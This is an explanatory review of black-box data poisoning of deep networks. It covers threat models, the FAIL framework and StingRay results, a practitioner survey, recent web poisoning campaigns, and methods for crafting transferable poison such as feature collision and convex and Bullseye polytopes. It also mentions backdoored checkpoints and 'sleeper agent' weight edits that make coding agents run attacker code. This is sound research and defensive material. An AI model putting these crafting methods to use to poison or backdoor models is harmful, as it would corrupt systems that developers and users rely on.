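# Black-box data poisoning of deep learning: realistic threats and how attacks and defences are evaluated

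## What is data poisoning, and when is it a black-box attack?

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker changes some of a machine-learning model's training examples, or adds new ones, so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. The problem has grown with deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks, because these networks need more data than anyone can check by hand. Developers gather it from websites, public archives and their own users. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this reliance on outside data with ordinary computer security, which tries to keep outsiders out. An outsider can leave altered material on the web for a crawler to collect, or send it straight to a service that learns from what it receives. In a familiar case from 2016, Microsoft's chatbot Tay picked up offensive statements from its users.

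In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and an attack on spam filters to 2008. Most of the later research deals with image classifiers, but large language models are also a concern because each stage of their training, from the first pass over web text to the later tuning, gives an attacker another opportunity to poison the data (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*). In an industry survey of 28 organisations cited in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020), respondents feared poisoning more than other attacks on machine learning.

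### Poisoning as a two-level problem

A developer trains an image classifier by fitting a neural network to labelled pictures, which means adjusting its weights, the many numbers that determine its behaviour. A loss function measures how far the network's predictions are from the labels. For each small batch of pictures, the training program computes how the loss changes with each weight (the gradient) and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. The network learns to distinguish otters from dogs using whatever patterns in the data lower the loss, rather than rules written by a person, and those patterns can include ones an attacker has put there.

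So the attacker never touches the weights and can only choose data that will push them somewhere useful. Let $D_c$ be the clean training data, $D_p$ the poison and $\theta$ the weights. An attacker who wants the model to give a particular picture $x_t$ the false label $y_{adv}$ faces this problem:

$$\min_{D_p \in \mathcal{C}} \; L_{adv}\big(x_t, y_{adv};\, \theta^*(D_p)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^*(D_p) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; L_{train}(D_c \cup D_p;\, \theta)$$

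The right-hand part is ordinary training. The victim, meaning whoever trains on the poisoned data, looks for weights that minimise the loss on clean data and poison together, and training ends at the weights $\theta^*$. On the left, the attacker searches a set $\mathcal{C}$ of permitted poisons for the one that makes the trained model assign the false label. Because one minimisation sits inside the other, researchers call this a bilevel problem. Goldblum and colleagues treat the other ways of making poison as shortcuts towards solving it.

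Without the restriction to $\mathcal{C}$, the answer would be trivial, as Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) observe in *Witches' Brew*. The attacker could put the target picture itself into the training set under the wrong label, and a deep network, which can fit almost anything, would memorise it.

With the restriction in place, the problem is very hard to solve for a deep network. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* that the attacker's loss depends on the poison only implicitly, through $\theta^*$. To know whether to make a pixel slightly lighter or darker, the attacker must work out how that change would affect the whole of training and shift the final weights. The inner problem can be solved exactly for support vector machines, an older and simpler kind of classifier, and Battista Biggio and colleagues used this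 to poison them in 2012. This is not feasible for deep networks, where an exact calculation would have to run back through every training step, roughly 100,000 in the setting of *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020), with numerical error growing along the way. An earlier method, from *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017), extended the two-level approach to neural networks by approximation, but it handled only one poison example at a time, and Goldblum and colleagues report that its inventors tried it only on a single-layer network.

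Randomness in training adds a second difficulty. A victim who trains from scratch starts with random weights and uses the data in random order, and the attacker knows neither. The attacker would ideally minimise their loss averaged over all the training runs the victim might carry out. Huang and colleagues found that poison fitted to a single network at a single point in its training failed to steer newly initialised networks. An approximate solution that works across many networks can therefore be a better attack than a perfect solution for one.

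### Three things an attacker may want

The formula above describes targeted poisoning, in which the model misclassifies one chosen input that the attacker leaves unaltered. Geiping and colleagues imagine a security system that classifies images of luggage. An attacker who wants one particular bag to pass as safe slightly alters a small part of the training images. The system does well on its tests and goes into service, and the fault appears only when it scans that bag.

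A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen mark, called the trigger. Schwarzschild and colleagues give the example of a vision system that fails to identify anyone whose shirt bears a certain symbol. The attacker has to tamper with the training data and later present the trigger to the model in use, but does not have to choose in advance which image to attack. In the formula, a loss over all inputs that carry the trigger replaces the loss on $x_t$. The simplest backdoors require no optimisation. The attacker stamps the trigger on some training images and changes their labels to the desired class, and the network learns to associate the two. Because this procedure does not use the victim's network, not knowing that network hinders the attacker much less than it does in targeted poisoning.

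An availability attack, also known as indiscriminate poisoning, lowers the quality of the whole model. In the 2008 attack on spam filters, the attacker sent spam filled with words from legitimate email. The filter learned to associate those words with spam and began to block legitimate messages. In the attacker's half of the formula, the goal becomes to maximise the error on ordinary inputs. NIST notes that the usual accuracy checks will normally reveal this damage, whereas a good targeted attack leaves overall accuracy almost unchanged.

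Some cases fall between these types, and the attacker is not always malicious. Some people alter their own portraits before posting them so that face-recognition companies cannot train models to identify them, which is technically data poisoning. They want the model to fail on every future photograph of themselves, but do not care how it performs on photographs of anyone else.

### Labels, perturbations and measures of success

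Poison also differs in whether its labels would look right to a person checking the data. Dirty-label poison has visibly wrong labels. In the backdoor attack of *Diversity Matters* (2026), for instance, the attacker picks images from other classes, applies the trigger and relabels them as the target class. Clean-label poison has labels that look right. The term goes back to *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), where a trusted authority assigns the labels and the attacker controls only the images. This also happens in practice with malware, where anyone can submit a file to a collection platform but antivirus tools assign its label. Because of this restriction, clean-label backdoors typically need more poison examples than dirty-label ones.

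Clean-label poison is inconspicuous only if the changes to each picture are small, so researchers limit them with a perturbation bound, written $\varepsilon$. A digital image stores each pixel's red, green and blue values as numbers from 0 to 255. A bound of $\varepsilon = 8$, or 8/255, means that each number may change by at most 8, about 3% of the range. The limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker may change every pixel. Published attacks have used bounds of 8, 16 and 25.5, and the differences are visible. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that one supposedly clean attack at 25.5 produced an extremely noisy aeroplane, and that another, which penalised large changes but didn't cap them, made a cat unrecognisable. Attacks with the same $\varepsilon$ can still allow different amounts of alteration, because some permit other changes too. Huang and colleagues, for example, use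 a bound of 8 but also allow a slight remapping of the image's colours.

The main measure is the attack success rate, which has two meanings. For backdoors, *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the fraction of triggered inputs that activate the backdoor in a poisoned model, so one trained model can supply thousands of observations. In targeted poisoning, each observation is a complete attack, in which the experimenter picks a target, crafts poison, trains a victim model and checks a single prediction. Huang and colleagues count a success only if the target receives the attacker's chosen label; any other error is a failure. Samples are small because every trial requires a new training run. Even with 100 trials, a measured rate of 92% has a standard error of 2.7 percentage points.

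Evaluations also report clean accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs that the poisoned model still classifies correctly. Targeted and backdoor attackers want it to stay high, while availability attackers try to lower it. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) reduced a face-recognition model's accuracy on protected people to 8% by altering their portraits within a perturbation limit of 8/255.

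The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned. For example, altering 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, gives a poisoning rate of 1%.

### What the attacker knows

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change. NIST groups attackers by knowledge into white-box, black-box and grey-box. White-box attackers know everything about the system, including its training data and design, while black-box attackers know little or nothing. Grey-box covers everything in between. White-box tests are useful as a worst case, even though few real attackers know so much.

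The terms "white-box" and "black-box" fit poisoning awkwardly, because the victim model usually does not exist yet when the attacker makes the poison. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) assumes the strongest white-box attacker, who knows the weights at every step of training and can adapt the attack as training proceeds. Xu and colleagues assume a weaker white-box attacker, who knows the clean data, the network's architecture (its layout of layers and connections) and the training scheme, but cannot predict the randomness in a particular run. Knowing the weights in advance is most plausible in transfer learning, where the victim takes a network already trained on one dataset and trains part or all of it further on another, because the original network may well be a public download.

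An evasion attack leaves training alone and alters the input to a model already in service. An attacker who cannot see inside the model can still send it a picture, read the answer, adjust the picture and try again. NIST reports that recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 such queries. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, give two reasons why the poisoner is worse off. The boundary between classes is unknown but fixed in an evasion attack, whereas in a poisoning attack it is set later by training, partly in response to the poison. The poisoner also cannot count on being able to query the victim. Poisoners can instead practise on a surrogate, a model of their own that stands in for the victim, and hope that the result transfers. One advantage they have is that the same poisoned pictures, once on the web, may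 affect several victims.

Poisoning also differs from evasion in who moves first. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, describe poisoning as a game in which the poisoner commits first and the trainer responds. Once a company has scraped an altered portrait, the portrait's owner cannot improve the alteration and will probably never learn whether it worked. The company can switch to a better model or wait for one. Fawkes, a portrait-altering tool with more than 500,000 downloads, came out in July 2020 and was ineffective against a face-recognition model published the following March. In evasion, the attacker has the advantage because the defender has to commit to a model and the attacker can adapt to it.

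However, *FRAME* (2025), a framework for assessing risks to machine-learning systems, includes "interactive" black-box poisoning, in which the attacker gets feedback during training or while the model is in service. Such feedback is plausible for a spam filter that its operator keeps retraining on incoming mail, but much less so for a model that a company trains once on a web crawl. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reports that most black-box poisoning attacks have relied on surrogate models rather than queries, and that the attackers usually have partial knowledge of the victim's data or model, despite the name "black-box".

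How partial varies a good deal from paper to paper:

| Source | Its term | What the attacker lacks | What the attacker still has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues | grey-box | the victim's initial weights and training procedure | the architecture |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues, transfer-learning tests | black-box | the victim's architecture and weights | another network pre-trained on the same data |
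| Zhu and colleagues | black-box | the victim's weights and outputs | a training set similar to the victim's |
| *Diversity Matters* | black-box | architecture, weights and training recipe | the complete clean training set |
| Abad and colleagues | black-box | any direct access to model or training data | indirect influence, such as stickers on a stop sign that someone may photograph |

Abad and colleagues would class an attacker who can insert samples into the training set as grey-box, though most of the field would call the same attacker black-box if they didn't know the network. The attacker in *Poison Frogs*, who knows the model and its weights but not the training data, is white-box to Zhu and colleagues but grey-box by NIST's definition. A success rate "in the black-box setting" therefore means little unless the reader knows what information the attacker lacked. Someone who posts pictures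 on the web without knowing the network, its weights or the training recipe may not have the victim's dataset either.

Schwarzschild and colleagues recreated the original tests of four well-known clean-label attacks and measured success rates of 69% to 92%. Three of the four attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time when the victim's architecture differed from that of the network used to craft the poison. It is therefore unclear how well the high published figures reflect the danger to real systems.

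## What can real attackers see and change?

The terms "white-box" and "black-box" are too coarse to describe what an outsider knows about a real system and which parts of its data they can alter. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a commercial malware detector. Its architecture may be public, while its training data are collected from customers' computers and kept private. An attacker can guess some of the properties the detector examines, such as the system calls a program makes, but not others, such as a reputation score the company keeps secret.

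### The FAIL framework

Suciu and colleagues therefore grade an attacker separately on features, algorithm, instances and leverage (FAIL). A feature is a measured property that a classifier takes as input, such as the brightness of a pixel or a permission that a phone app requests. An example is a list of features, $\mathbf{x} = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, and the four dimensions are as follows.

| Dimension | What it records | Example of a limit |
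|---|---|---|
| Features | which of the $x_i$ the attacker can read | the attacker does not know the camera angle of a self-driving car |
| Algorithm | the learning method the attacker uses to make poison, which may differ from the victim's | the company keeps its network design secret |
| Instances | the labelled training examples the attacker has | the victim's malware samples are private |
| Leverage | which of the $x_i$ the attacker can change | the attacker can tweet about a software flaw but cannot edit its entry in a public database |

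An attacker who does not fully know the victim's features, algorithm or training instances has to design the attack using an inaccurate surrogate model. Limited leverage, where the attacker can change only some features, does not affect the surrogate but restricts the poison, and the unchanged features may cancel out the changed ones. Earlier tests of transferability had mostly varied one of these dimensions at a time, often the algorithm, but security companies often rely on keeping their features secret instead.

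Suciu and colleagues treat the number of examples an attacker can insert as a budget rather than as one of the four dimensions. The experimenter sets this budget separately for each attack.

### StingRay, and what happens when its attacker knows less

To try out the framework, Suciu and colleagues built StingRay, a targeted clean-label attack. It starts from examples that already have the label the attacker wants and that resemble the target, and it makes some of their features more like the target's. It discards any altered example that noticeably harms the surrogate on its own. The process ends when the surrogate, retrained with the poison, misclassifies the target, or when the budget runs out. The attacker also gives up if the surrogate's general performance falls too far, which Suciu and colleagues measure with a performance drop ratio:

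$$\text{PDR} = \frac{\text{performance of the poisoned classifier}}{\text{performance of the clean classifier}}$$

A ratio of 0.97 means that the poisoned classifier keeps 97% of its original performance.

The full FAIL analysis covered two victim models. One was a small neural network that classifies CIFAR-10 images with 78% accuracy. The attacks on it used 100 targets, with up to 64 poison images for each. The other was Drebin, a support vector machine that detects malicious Android apps from 545,333 features. The analysis included 1,717 attacks on Drebin, each with at most 425 poisoned apps (0.5% of the training set).

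Each pair of numbers in the table gives the success rate the attacker saw on the surrogate, then the rate on the victim when the attacker launched only the attacks that had seemed to work. Some cells have more than one pair because the experimenters tried several degrees or kinds of limitation.

| Attacker's limitation | Images: expected → achieved | Malware: expected → achieved |
|---|---|---|
| None (white-box) | 78% → 70% | 50% → 50% |
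| Reads only some features | 87% → 63%; 84% → 71% | 79% → 3%; 77% → 12% |
| Uses a different algorithm or settings | 83% → 65%; 75% → 67% | 42% → 33%; 38% → 35% |
| Has only part of the victim's training set | 73% → 68% | 69% → 27% |
| Has a training set that differs from the victim's | 82% → 69%; 70% → 62% | 53% → 21%; 36% → 29% |
| Can change only some features | 80% → 70%; 80% → 71%; 83% → 78% | 32% → 32% |

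Hiding features from the attacker almost defeated the attack on the malware detector. An attacker who could read a fifth of the features expected to succeed 79% of the time but succeeded only 3% of the time. Even with 60% of the features, the achieved rate was only 12%, because a surrogate trained on the visible features imitated the real detector poorly. Limiting the attacker's leverage, meaning which features it could change, also reduced success. The rate fell from 50% to 32% when the attacker could change only features from an app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions and components. An attacker with the same restriction and only 1% of the training data expected a 73% success rate and achieved 12%. Real attackers see only the expected rate, so someone in this position would be badly overconfident.

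The image classifier was much less sensitive. Using a surrogate with one layer fewer, or with narrower layers, lowered the attacker's success rate by only a few percentage points, and Suciu and colleagues conclude that keeping an architecture secret gives little protection. This seems to conflict with the tests by Schwarzschild and colleagues, in which most attacks failed on an unfamiliar architecture, but these surrogates were only slightly smaller versions of the target network. An attacker who has to guess between quite different families of network could do far worse.

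The small differences among the image results are also uncertain, because with 100 targets, a success rate near 70% has a standard error of almost 5 points. Chance alone could explain the odd finding that attackers who could alter fewer pixels did slightly better than the white-box attacker. Even the white-box attacker's success rate dropped from 78% to 70%, though the surrogate and the victim had the same design and data. Suciu and colleagues attribute this drop to randomness in the training software, which changed the order in which the network processed the images.

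The image attack also lets the attacker control how much of each training batch is poison, a power that the four dimensions do not record. The victim updates an already trained network on batches of 32 images, of which 4, 16 or all 32 are poison, and the experimenters used whichever proportion worked best. Someone who posts pictures on the web cannot control how a victim groups them into batches, and their pictures would hardly ever fill one.

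Suciu and colleagues also tested an evasion attack under the same restrictions, using handwritten digits. It succeeded 80% of the time with full knowledge, 10% to 20% with a smaller surrogate network, and 3% to 7% when the attacker saw only cropped images. The attacker couldn't query the victim and correct mistakes, so the results are weak evidence about evasion with feedback. They do suggest that evasion is no easier than poisoning when both rely on a surrogate alone.

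A clean-label attacker also depends on the labeller giving the poison the intended label. Suciu and colleagues tested this for malware by submitting 19,632 altered apps to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus tools. For 7,785 of them, the original app was labelled harmless in Drebin but now counted as malicious, probably because antivirus tools had improved since then. Of the other 11,847 altered apps, 89% passed as harmless. An attacker who starts with apps that still count as harmless can therefore expect most of the poison to get the intended label, at least for this kind of file.

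Two further applications show that a system is harder to poison when outsiders can change only some of its inputs. The first uses Twitter posts and vulnerability databases to predict which software flaws criminals will exploit. Its training examples are the flaws listed in the databases, so the attacker can't add new ones and can only post tweets about existing ones. The StingRay attack succeeded in 6% of 1,932 attempts, even though the attacker knew everything about the classifier. The second application predicts which organisations will suffer a data breach, partly from blacklists of suspicious internet addresses. An attacker who had compromised a blacklist could influence the records of many organisations, and succeeded 63% of the time. An attacker who had broken into a few organisations could damage only the reputations of those organisations, and succeeded 5% of the time.

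Existing defences did worse than these built-in limits. One of them, Reject on Negative Impact, retrains the classifier with and without each suspicious example and removes those that lower its performance. It corrected none of the successful malware attacks on which it finished running, because StingRay selects poison examples that each do little harm. For the image network, it would have had to train more than 50,000 classifiers for each level of harm it tested. A variant that measured performance only on the misclassified target corrected 15% of the malware attacks, but it needs to know which input the attacker targeted.

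### What practitioners said about access

FAIL can be used to describe a realistic attacker, but not to measure how common each kind is. To find out, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry about which parts of a system outsiders could reach. They collected the answers between April and July 2023, so the figures are more than three years old. An earlier survey by Grosse's group had found cases of poisoning in practice, but not how many companies were exposed.

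Most participants (71.6%) said that outsiders could not access their training data, and 6.6% said that the data were public. Only 4.7%, or about 13 people, worked with systems where outsiders could access both the training data and the trained model's inputs, which a backdoor attack requires.

These figures cover only the final training set, and an outsider may be able to tamper with data before the company collects it. Among participants whose training data were closed to outsiders, 47.1% used nothing from public sources, but at least 42% used some, and 17% got more than half of their data from them. Indirect access through a public source could therefore be fairly common, even though direct access is rare. The survey could not establish what checks companies make on public data before using it.

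Grosse and colleagues then compared these shares with the amounts of poison used in published experiments, taken from the survey of attacks by Cinà and colleagues. Of 16 poisoning papers, 13 altered 10% to 30% of the training data and three altered more. Of 32 backdoor papers, 20 altered 10% to 30% and 12 altered less than 10%. Among the practitioners, 30.3% drew none of their data from public sources, 20.4% drew less than 10%, fewer than 10.7% drew 10% to 30%, and fewer than 30.3% drew more than 30%. Grosse and colleagues conclude that many papers studied a setting that is rare in practice.

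The conclusion is probably right, but the comparison doesn't quite establish it. Even if few companies are in the middle range, an attack that alters 20% of the data could also hit a company that gets 80% of its data from public sources. Grosse and colleagues make a similar point about smaller attacks. An attack that alters 5% of the data falls in the lowest range, which contains 20.4% of participants, but it could affect 40.6% if the count includes everyone with at least that much public data.

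The public share of the training data is only an upper limit on what one attacker can alter, which is a better reason to doubt the published amounts. If a company takes a fifth of its data from a thousand websites, the owner of one site controls a tiny part of that fifth. To reach even 10%, an attacker would need to control a whole source or a very large number of pages or accounts. Grosse and colleagues consider experiments with much smaller amounts the most useful, and they mention a few vision papers that alter less than 3%.

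### Why many black boxes are partly known

In the same survey, 48.1% of participants said they fine-tuned third-party models, meaning they trained them further on their own data. Only 24.3% said they used no third-party models. Fine-tuning is a form of transfer learning, so if the original model is publicly downloadable, an attacker can craft poison against its architecture and starting weights without seeing the company's system.

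The attacker still doesn't have the company's own data or know its training settings and which layers it retrains. They also have to find out or guess which model the company started from, though guessing may be easy if a few models dominate the field. In FAIL's terms, such an attacker is strong on the algorithm dimension but may be weak on instances, and the StingRay results for malware suggest that weakness on instances can still limit an attack's success. Not all third-party models are public, so the share of victims whose starting model an outsider could download is probably below 48.1%.

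Fine-tuning also exposes a company to backdoors in the original model, which its publisher can plant before anyone downloads it. Grosse and colleagues note that this attack doesn't require altering the victim's training data, and 12 of the 32 backdoor papers they considered dealt with fine-tuning. The 4.7% figure therefore underestimates exposure to backdoors in general, though not to backdoors that an outsider plants directly in the training data.

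Other kinds of access were more common. About 39.5% of participants let outsiders query their models, which could help a poisoner check whether an attack had worked. Outsiders could obtain the model itself in only 7.7% of cases.

The sample limits how far these percentages generalise. Grosse and colleagues recruited through personal contacts, social media and online communities, and the participants were disproportionately European and all spoke English. The stated margin of error, about 6 percentage points, covers chance variation but not bias in who was recruited. A quarter of participants left at least one of the main access questions unanswered. The answers are also self-reported, so they cover only the access that practitioners knew about. Questions about how easily practitioners would notice an attack produced no usable data.

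The participants' work also differed from training large language models on web text. More than half used data with at most 1,000 features per example, and datasets like ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, were uncommon. Grosse and colleagues excluded people who only used products such as ChatGPT. The survey is therefore good evidence about ordinary companies that built or adapted models in 2023, but not about the few companies that crawl much of the web.

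### Campaigns against web-trained models

The poisoners who have announced themselves target those few companies. The members of Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, want to damage AI models in general because they consider machine intelligence a threat to humanity. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports that they ask website owners to place links to poisoned data in their pages, where AI companies' crawlers will find them. An insider told the news site The Register that the data consist of code with logic errors and other bugs, and that the members work for major US AI companies.

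This is an availability attack, cruder than those in the research literature. It does not need a surrogate model or any knowledge of the victim's network, and its reach depends on how much space sympathetic site owners provide. The members' reported jobs could give some of them inside knowledge, but the published method does not depend on it. Landymore gives no figure for any damage to a model and leaves open how many sites will take part and whether AI companies can filter the material out. There is evidence that the group has attempted the attack and intends to carry it out on a large scale, but no evidence yet that it has affected a model.

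Members of r/poisonai, a community on the discussion site Reddit, write false stories for AI companies to collect, and they have come closer to a visible success. The community had 46,000 followers by August 2026, seven months after it began, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). One of its running jokes was that the US vice president, JD Vance, had died of rabies after infecting President Trump. In June, the search engine DuckDuckGo answered questions about whether Trump was dead with an AI-written summary saying he had died of rabies on June 7.

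DuckDuckGo's AI tool did produce the false summary, but the incident is poor evidence of data poisoning. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, attributes the error partly to the Reddit campaign and partly to the tool combining several sources badly. The tool uses models from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, and writes its summaries from search results, so it can repeat a false page without any change to a model's weights. The timing also suggests that training was not the cause. The hoax gave June 7 as the date of death and Dellinger reported the error on June 25, which leaves very little time to train a model on the posts and deploy it.

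If the false story comes from a search result, removing the page or ranking it lower can correct the answer. AdNews found that the error appeared to have gone by August. A model that had learned the story in training might repeat it without searching the web, and would be harder to correct. Nobody has reported testing whether models do this with the r/poisonai stories. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that these attacks were "pretty effective" at influencing AI systems, but the article includes no measurement beyond the DuckDuckGo case.

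Reddit said it had taken no action against r/poisonai because its posts were clearly satire. Ford also compared the group's methods to how companies write web pages to make AI systems mention their brands. Businesses with something to sell have a steadier motive than pranksters, and would prefer a small, lasting change to an absurd one that attracts news coverage.

A third kind of attacker targets developers who download datasets and models. *Trained to betray*, written for Microsoft by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (November 2026), discusses poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) and poisoned datasets for post-training, the stage in which a developer adapts a model that has already learned from a large body of text. It focuses on poison that leads coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, to execute an attacker's code on the victim's computer.

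A person who publishes a dataset controls every example in it, and if a developer trains on that dataset alone, the attacker can poison a much larger share of the training data than would be feasible on the open web. A person who publishes a checkpoint has still more power, because they choose the network and train it themselves. The main thing they cannot control is the developer's later fine-tuning. Either attacker must first persuade someone to use the file, and success rates in laboratory tests don't account for the chance that this fails.

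The capabilities of such files do not show how often anyone releases them to catch real victims. On the day of Microsoft's account, Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, reported on related work by the company's researchers, who created a backdoor by editing a model's weights directly. Microsoft said it had not yet seen anyone use that technique outside research.

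## How is poison made for a network the attacker cannot inspect?

An attacker who leaves altered pictures on the web cannot test them on the victim's network, so most published attacks use surrogate networks in its place. Whether poison that misleads a surrogate also misleads the victim depends on what the attack tries to do inside the network. The best-known methods date from 2018 to 2021 and were tested mostly on small image classifiers, so their success rates are not estimates of the danger to current systems.

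### Copying the target's features

An image classifier has two parts. The earlier layers turn a picture into a list of numbers, its feature vector, and the last layer divides the space of feature vectors into classes with flat boundaries. In transfer learning, the victim often freezes the earlier layers and trains only the last one. The feature-collision attack in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* relies on this. The attacker takes a base image $x_b$ from the class that the target should end up in, and alters it until the network gives it nearly the same features as the target $x_t$:

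$$x_p = \arg\min_x \; \|\phi(x) - \phi(x_t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - x_b\|^2$$

$\phi$ stands for the layers that compute the features. The first term brings the poison's features close to the target's, the second keeps the poison looking like the base image to a person, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. Suppose the base image shows a dog and the target shows a fish. A human checker labels the poison "dog". When the victim trains the last layer, the decision boundary shifts to put the poison on the dog side, and the fish ends up there too because its features are almost the same.

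In *Poison Frogs*, one poison image was enough for the attack to succeed in all 1,099 trials of a dog-versus-fish task on a pre-trained InceptionV3 network. The task suited the attacker because the last layer had 2,048 weights and was trained on only 1,801 images, so it could fit the poison exactly. The attack was also white-box, since the attacker crafted the poison on the same network that the victim froze. The paper therefore reports no black-box success rate.

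Retraining every layer made the attack much harder. A single poison image failed because the early layers learned to tell it apart from the target. The attacker needed 50 poison images, each with the target image blended in at 30% opacity, to succeed about 60% of the time on one pair of classes.

### A small example of failed transfer

A collision on one network may not be a collision on another. In a simple example, each picture consists of two numbers, $(x_1, x_2)$, with the base image at $(0,0)$ and the target at $(1,1)$. The attacker's surrogate computes a single feature, $x_1$, so the smallest change that gives the base image the target's feature moves it to $(1,0)$. The surrogate assigns 1 to both this poison and the target, so they collide exactly.

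The victim's network computes a different feature, $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$. Its value is 0 for the base image, 1.4 for the target and 0.6 for the poison, so the poison closes only 43% of the gap between base and target. The network can place its class boundary anywhere between 0.6 and 1.4 and label the poison and the target correctly.

If the attacker adds a second surrogate that computes $x_2$, the only poison that matches the target on both surrogates is $(1,1)$. This poison also matches the target on any victim whose feature is a weighted sum of $x_1$ and $x_2$. This is the reason for using an ensemble, meaning several surrogates at once. The surrogates have to differ, though. A second surrogate that computed $2x_1$ would have added nothing, because $(1,0)$ already matches the target on it.

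However, $(1,1)$ is the target itself, so the poison no longer resembles the base image. If the attacker may change each number by at most 0.5, the best available poison is $(0.5, 0.5)$, for which the victim computes 0.7, half of the target's 1.4. More surrogates cannot improve on this, because the obstacle is now the limit on changes. An ensemble also does not help with a property that none of its members uses. Suppose each picture has a third number, so that the target is $(1,1,1)$. The two surrogates ignore the third number, so $(1,1,0)$ matches the target perfectly on both. A victim that computes $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_3$ again gets 0.6 for the poison and 1.4 for the target.

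Zhu and colleagues encountered the first of these limits with real photographs. They made each poison image collide with a target fish on every network in an ensemble, which required matching hundreds or thousands of features per network. The optimisation did this by drawing the fish into the poison. One picture of a hook contained almost a whole fish, which a human checker would notice.

### Surrounding the target

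Their own attack asks for less. Several poisons surround the target in feature space, and none of them has to match it. The name "convex polytope" refers to the solid shape that has the poisons as its corners. If a linear classifier labels every corner "ship", it must also label everything inside the shape "ship", because flat boundaries cannot cut out a piece of the interior without cutting off a corner. With $k$ poisons and $m$ surrogates, let $t_i$ be the target's feature vector on surrogate $i$, and $f_{ij}$ the feature vector of poison $j$ on the same surrogate. The attacker adjusts the poisons and a set of coefficients $c_{ij}$ to minimise

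$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\big\|t_i - \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_{ij} f_{ij}\big\|^2}{\|t_i\|^2}$$

where the coefficients are never negative and add up to 1 for each surrogate, and each poison stays within the perturbation bound. The coefficients record where inside the shape the target lies, and they may differ from one surrogate to another. This gives the attack a better reason to transfer. The victim's feature space will distort the shape, but the target may still be somewhere inside it.

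Zhu and colleagues tried to make victims classify particular CIFAR-10 frogs as ships. They crafted the poison on 18 surrogates of six architectures with dropout, which randomly switches off some neurons and in effect gave them many more slightly different networks. Each victim trained only its last layer, using 500 images. Five of these were poison, a poisoning rate of 1%, but they made up a tenth of the ships. Two of the eight victims had architectures that none of the surrogates shared. Their attack's success rate was near or above 50% on most victims, while feature collision on the same surrogates never exceeded 50%.

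The attack had almost no effect on victims that retrained every layer. Applying the same objective to several layers of each surrogate at once raised its success rate above 60% on architectures in the ensemble, but the attack still hardly transferred to GoogLeNet, whose design differed more from the surrogates.

The optimisation has no reason to continue once the target is inside the shape. As Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, pointed out, the target therefore tends to end up near the edge, where a slight distortion can push it out. Their attack fixes every coefficient at $1/k$ and adjusts only the poisons, to minimise

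$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\big\|t_i - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} f_{ij}\big\|^2}{\|t_i\|^2}$$

This moves the centre of the poisons onto the target. In the two-number example, the first surrogate maps the poisons at $(-1,0)$ and $(1.1,0)$ to −1 and 1.1, which only just surround the target at 1. The victim maps the same poisons to −0.6 and 0.66, and the target to 1.4, well outside them. Moving the second poison to $(3,0)$ puts the target exactly halfway between the poisons on the surrogate. The victim now maps the poisons to −0.6 and 1.8, so the target lies between them there too, but the move requires a much larger change to the picture.

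Aghakhani and colleagues tested this explanation with nine sets of uneven coefficients. The more even sets generally did better, especially on unfamiliar architectures. The average success rate of a strengthened version of their attack was about 7 percentage points higher than that of the original polytope attack when the victim trained only its last layer, and about 27 points higher when it retrained everything. In the full-retraining test, the gain was about 24 points on three of the four unfamiliar architectures, and neither attack worked on the fourth, GoogLeNet.

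The gains depended largely on surrogates and victims learning from the same 48,000 images, as they did in the main experiments. When Aghakhani and colleagues trained them on separate halves of that collection, the success rates of both attacks fell to between 20% and 25%, and centring the target gave hardly any advantage. Even then, the attacker had images from the same collection, which is more than someone guessing at a company's private data would have.

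Having many surrogates also mattered. The common protocol of Schwarzschild and colleagues gives the attacker one surrogate and a much tighter perturbation bound. Under that protocol, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85% of the time on the network used to craft the poison, but only 10% on a network of the same architecture with different weights.

Some failures came from the victim's training data rather than the surrogates. Aghakhani and colleagues found that the attack failed mostly because the training set contained ordinary frog images that the network represented as very similar to the target. These images kept the target in its proper class and sometimes pulled poisons into that class too. Doubling the permitted perturbation made almost no difference, but adding enough poisons to outnumber the frogs helped. In a shorter run of the attack, the success rate rose from 28% with three poisons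 to 42.5% with five and 57.75% with ten.

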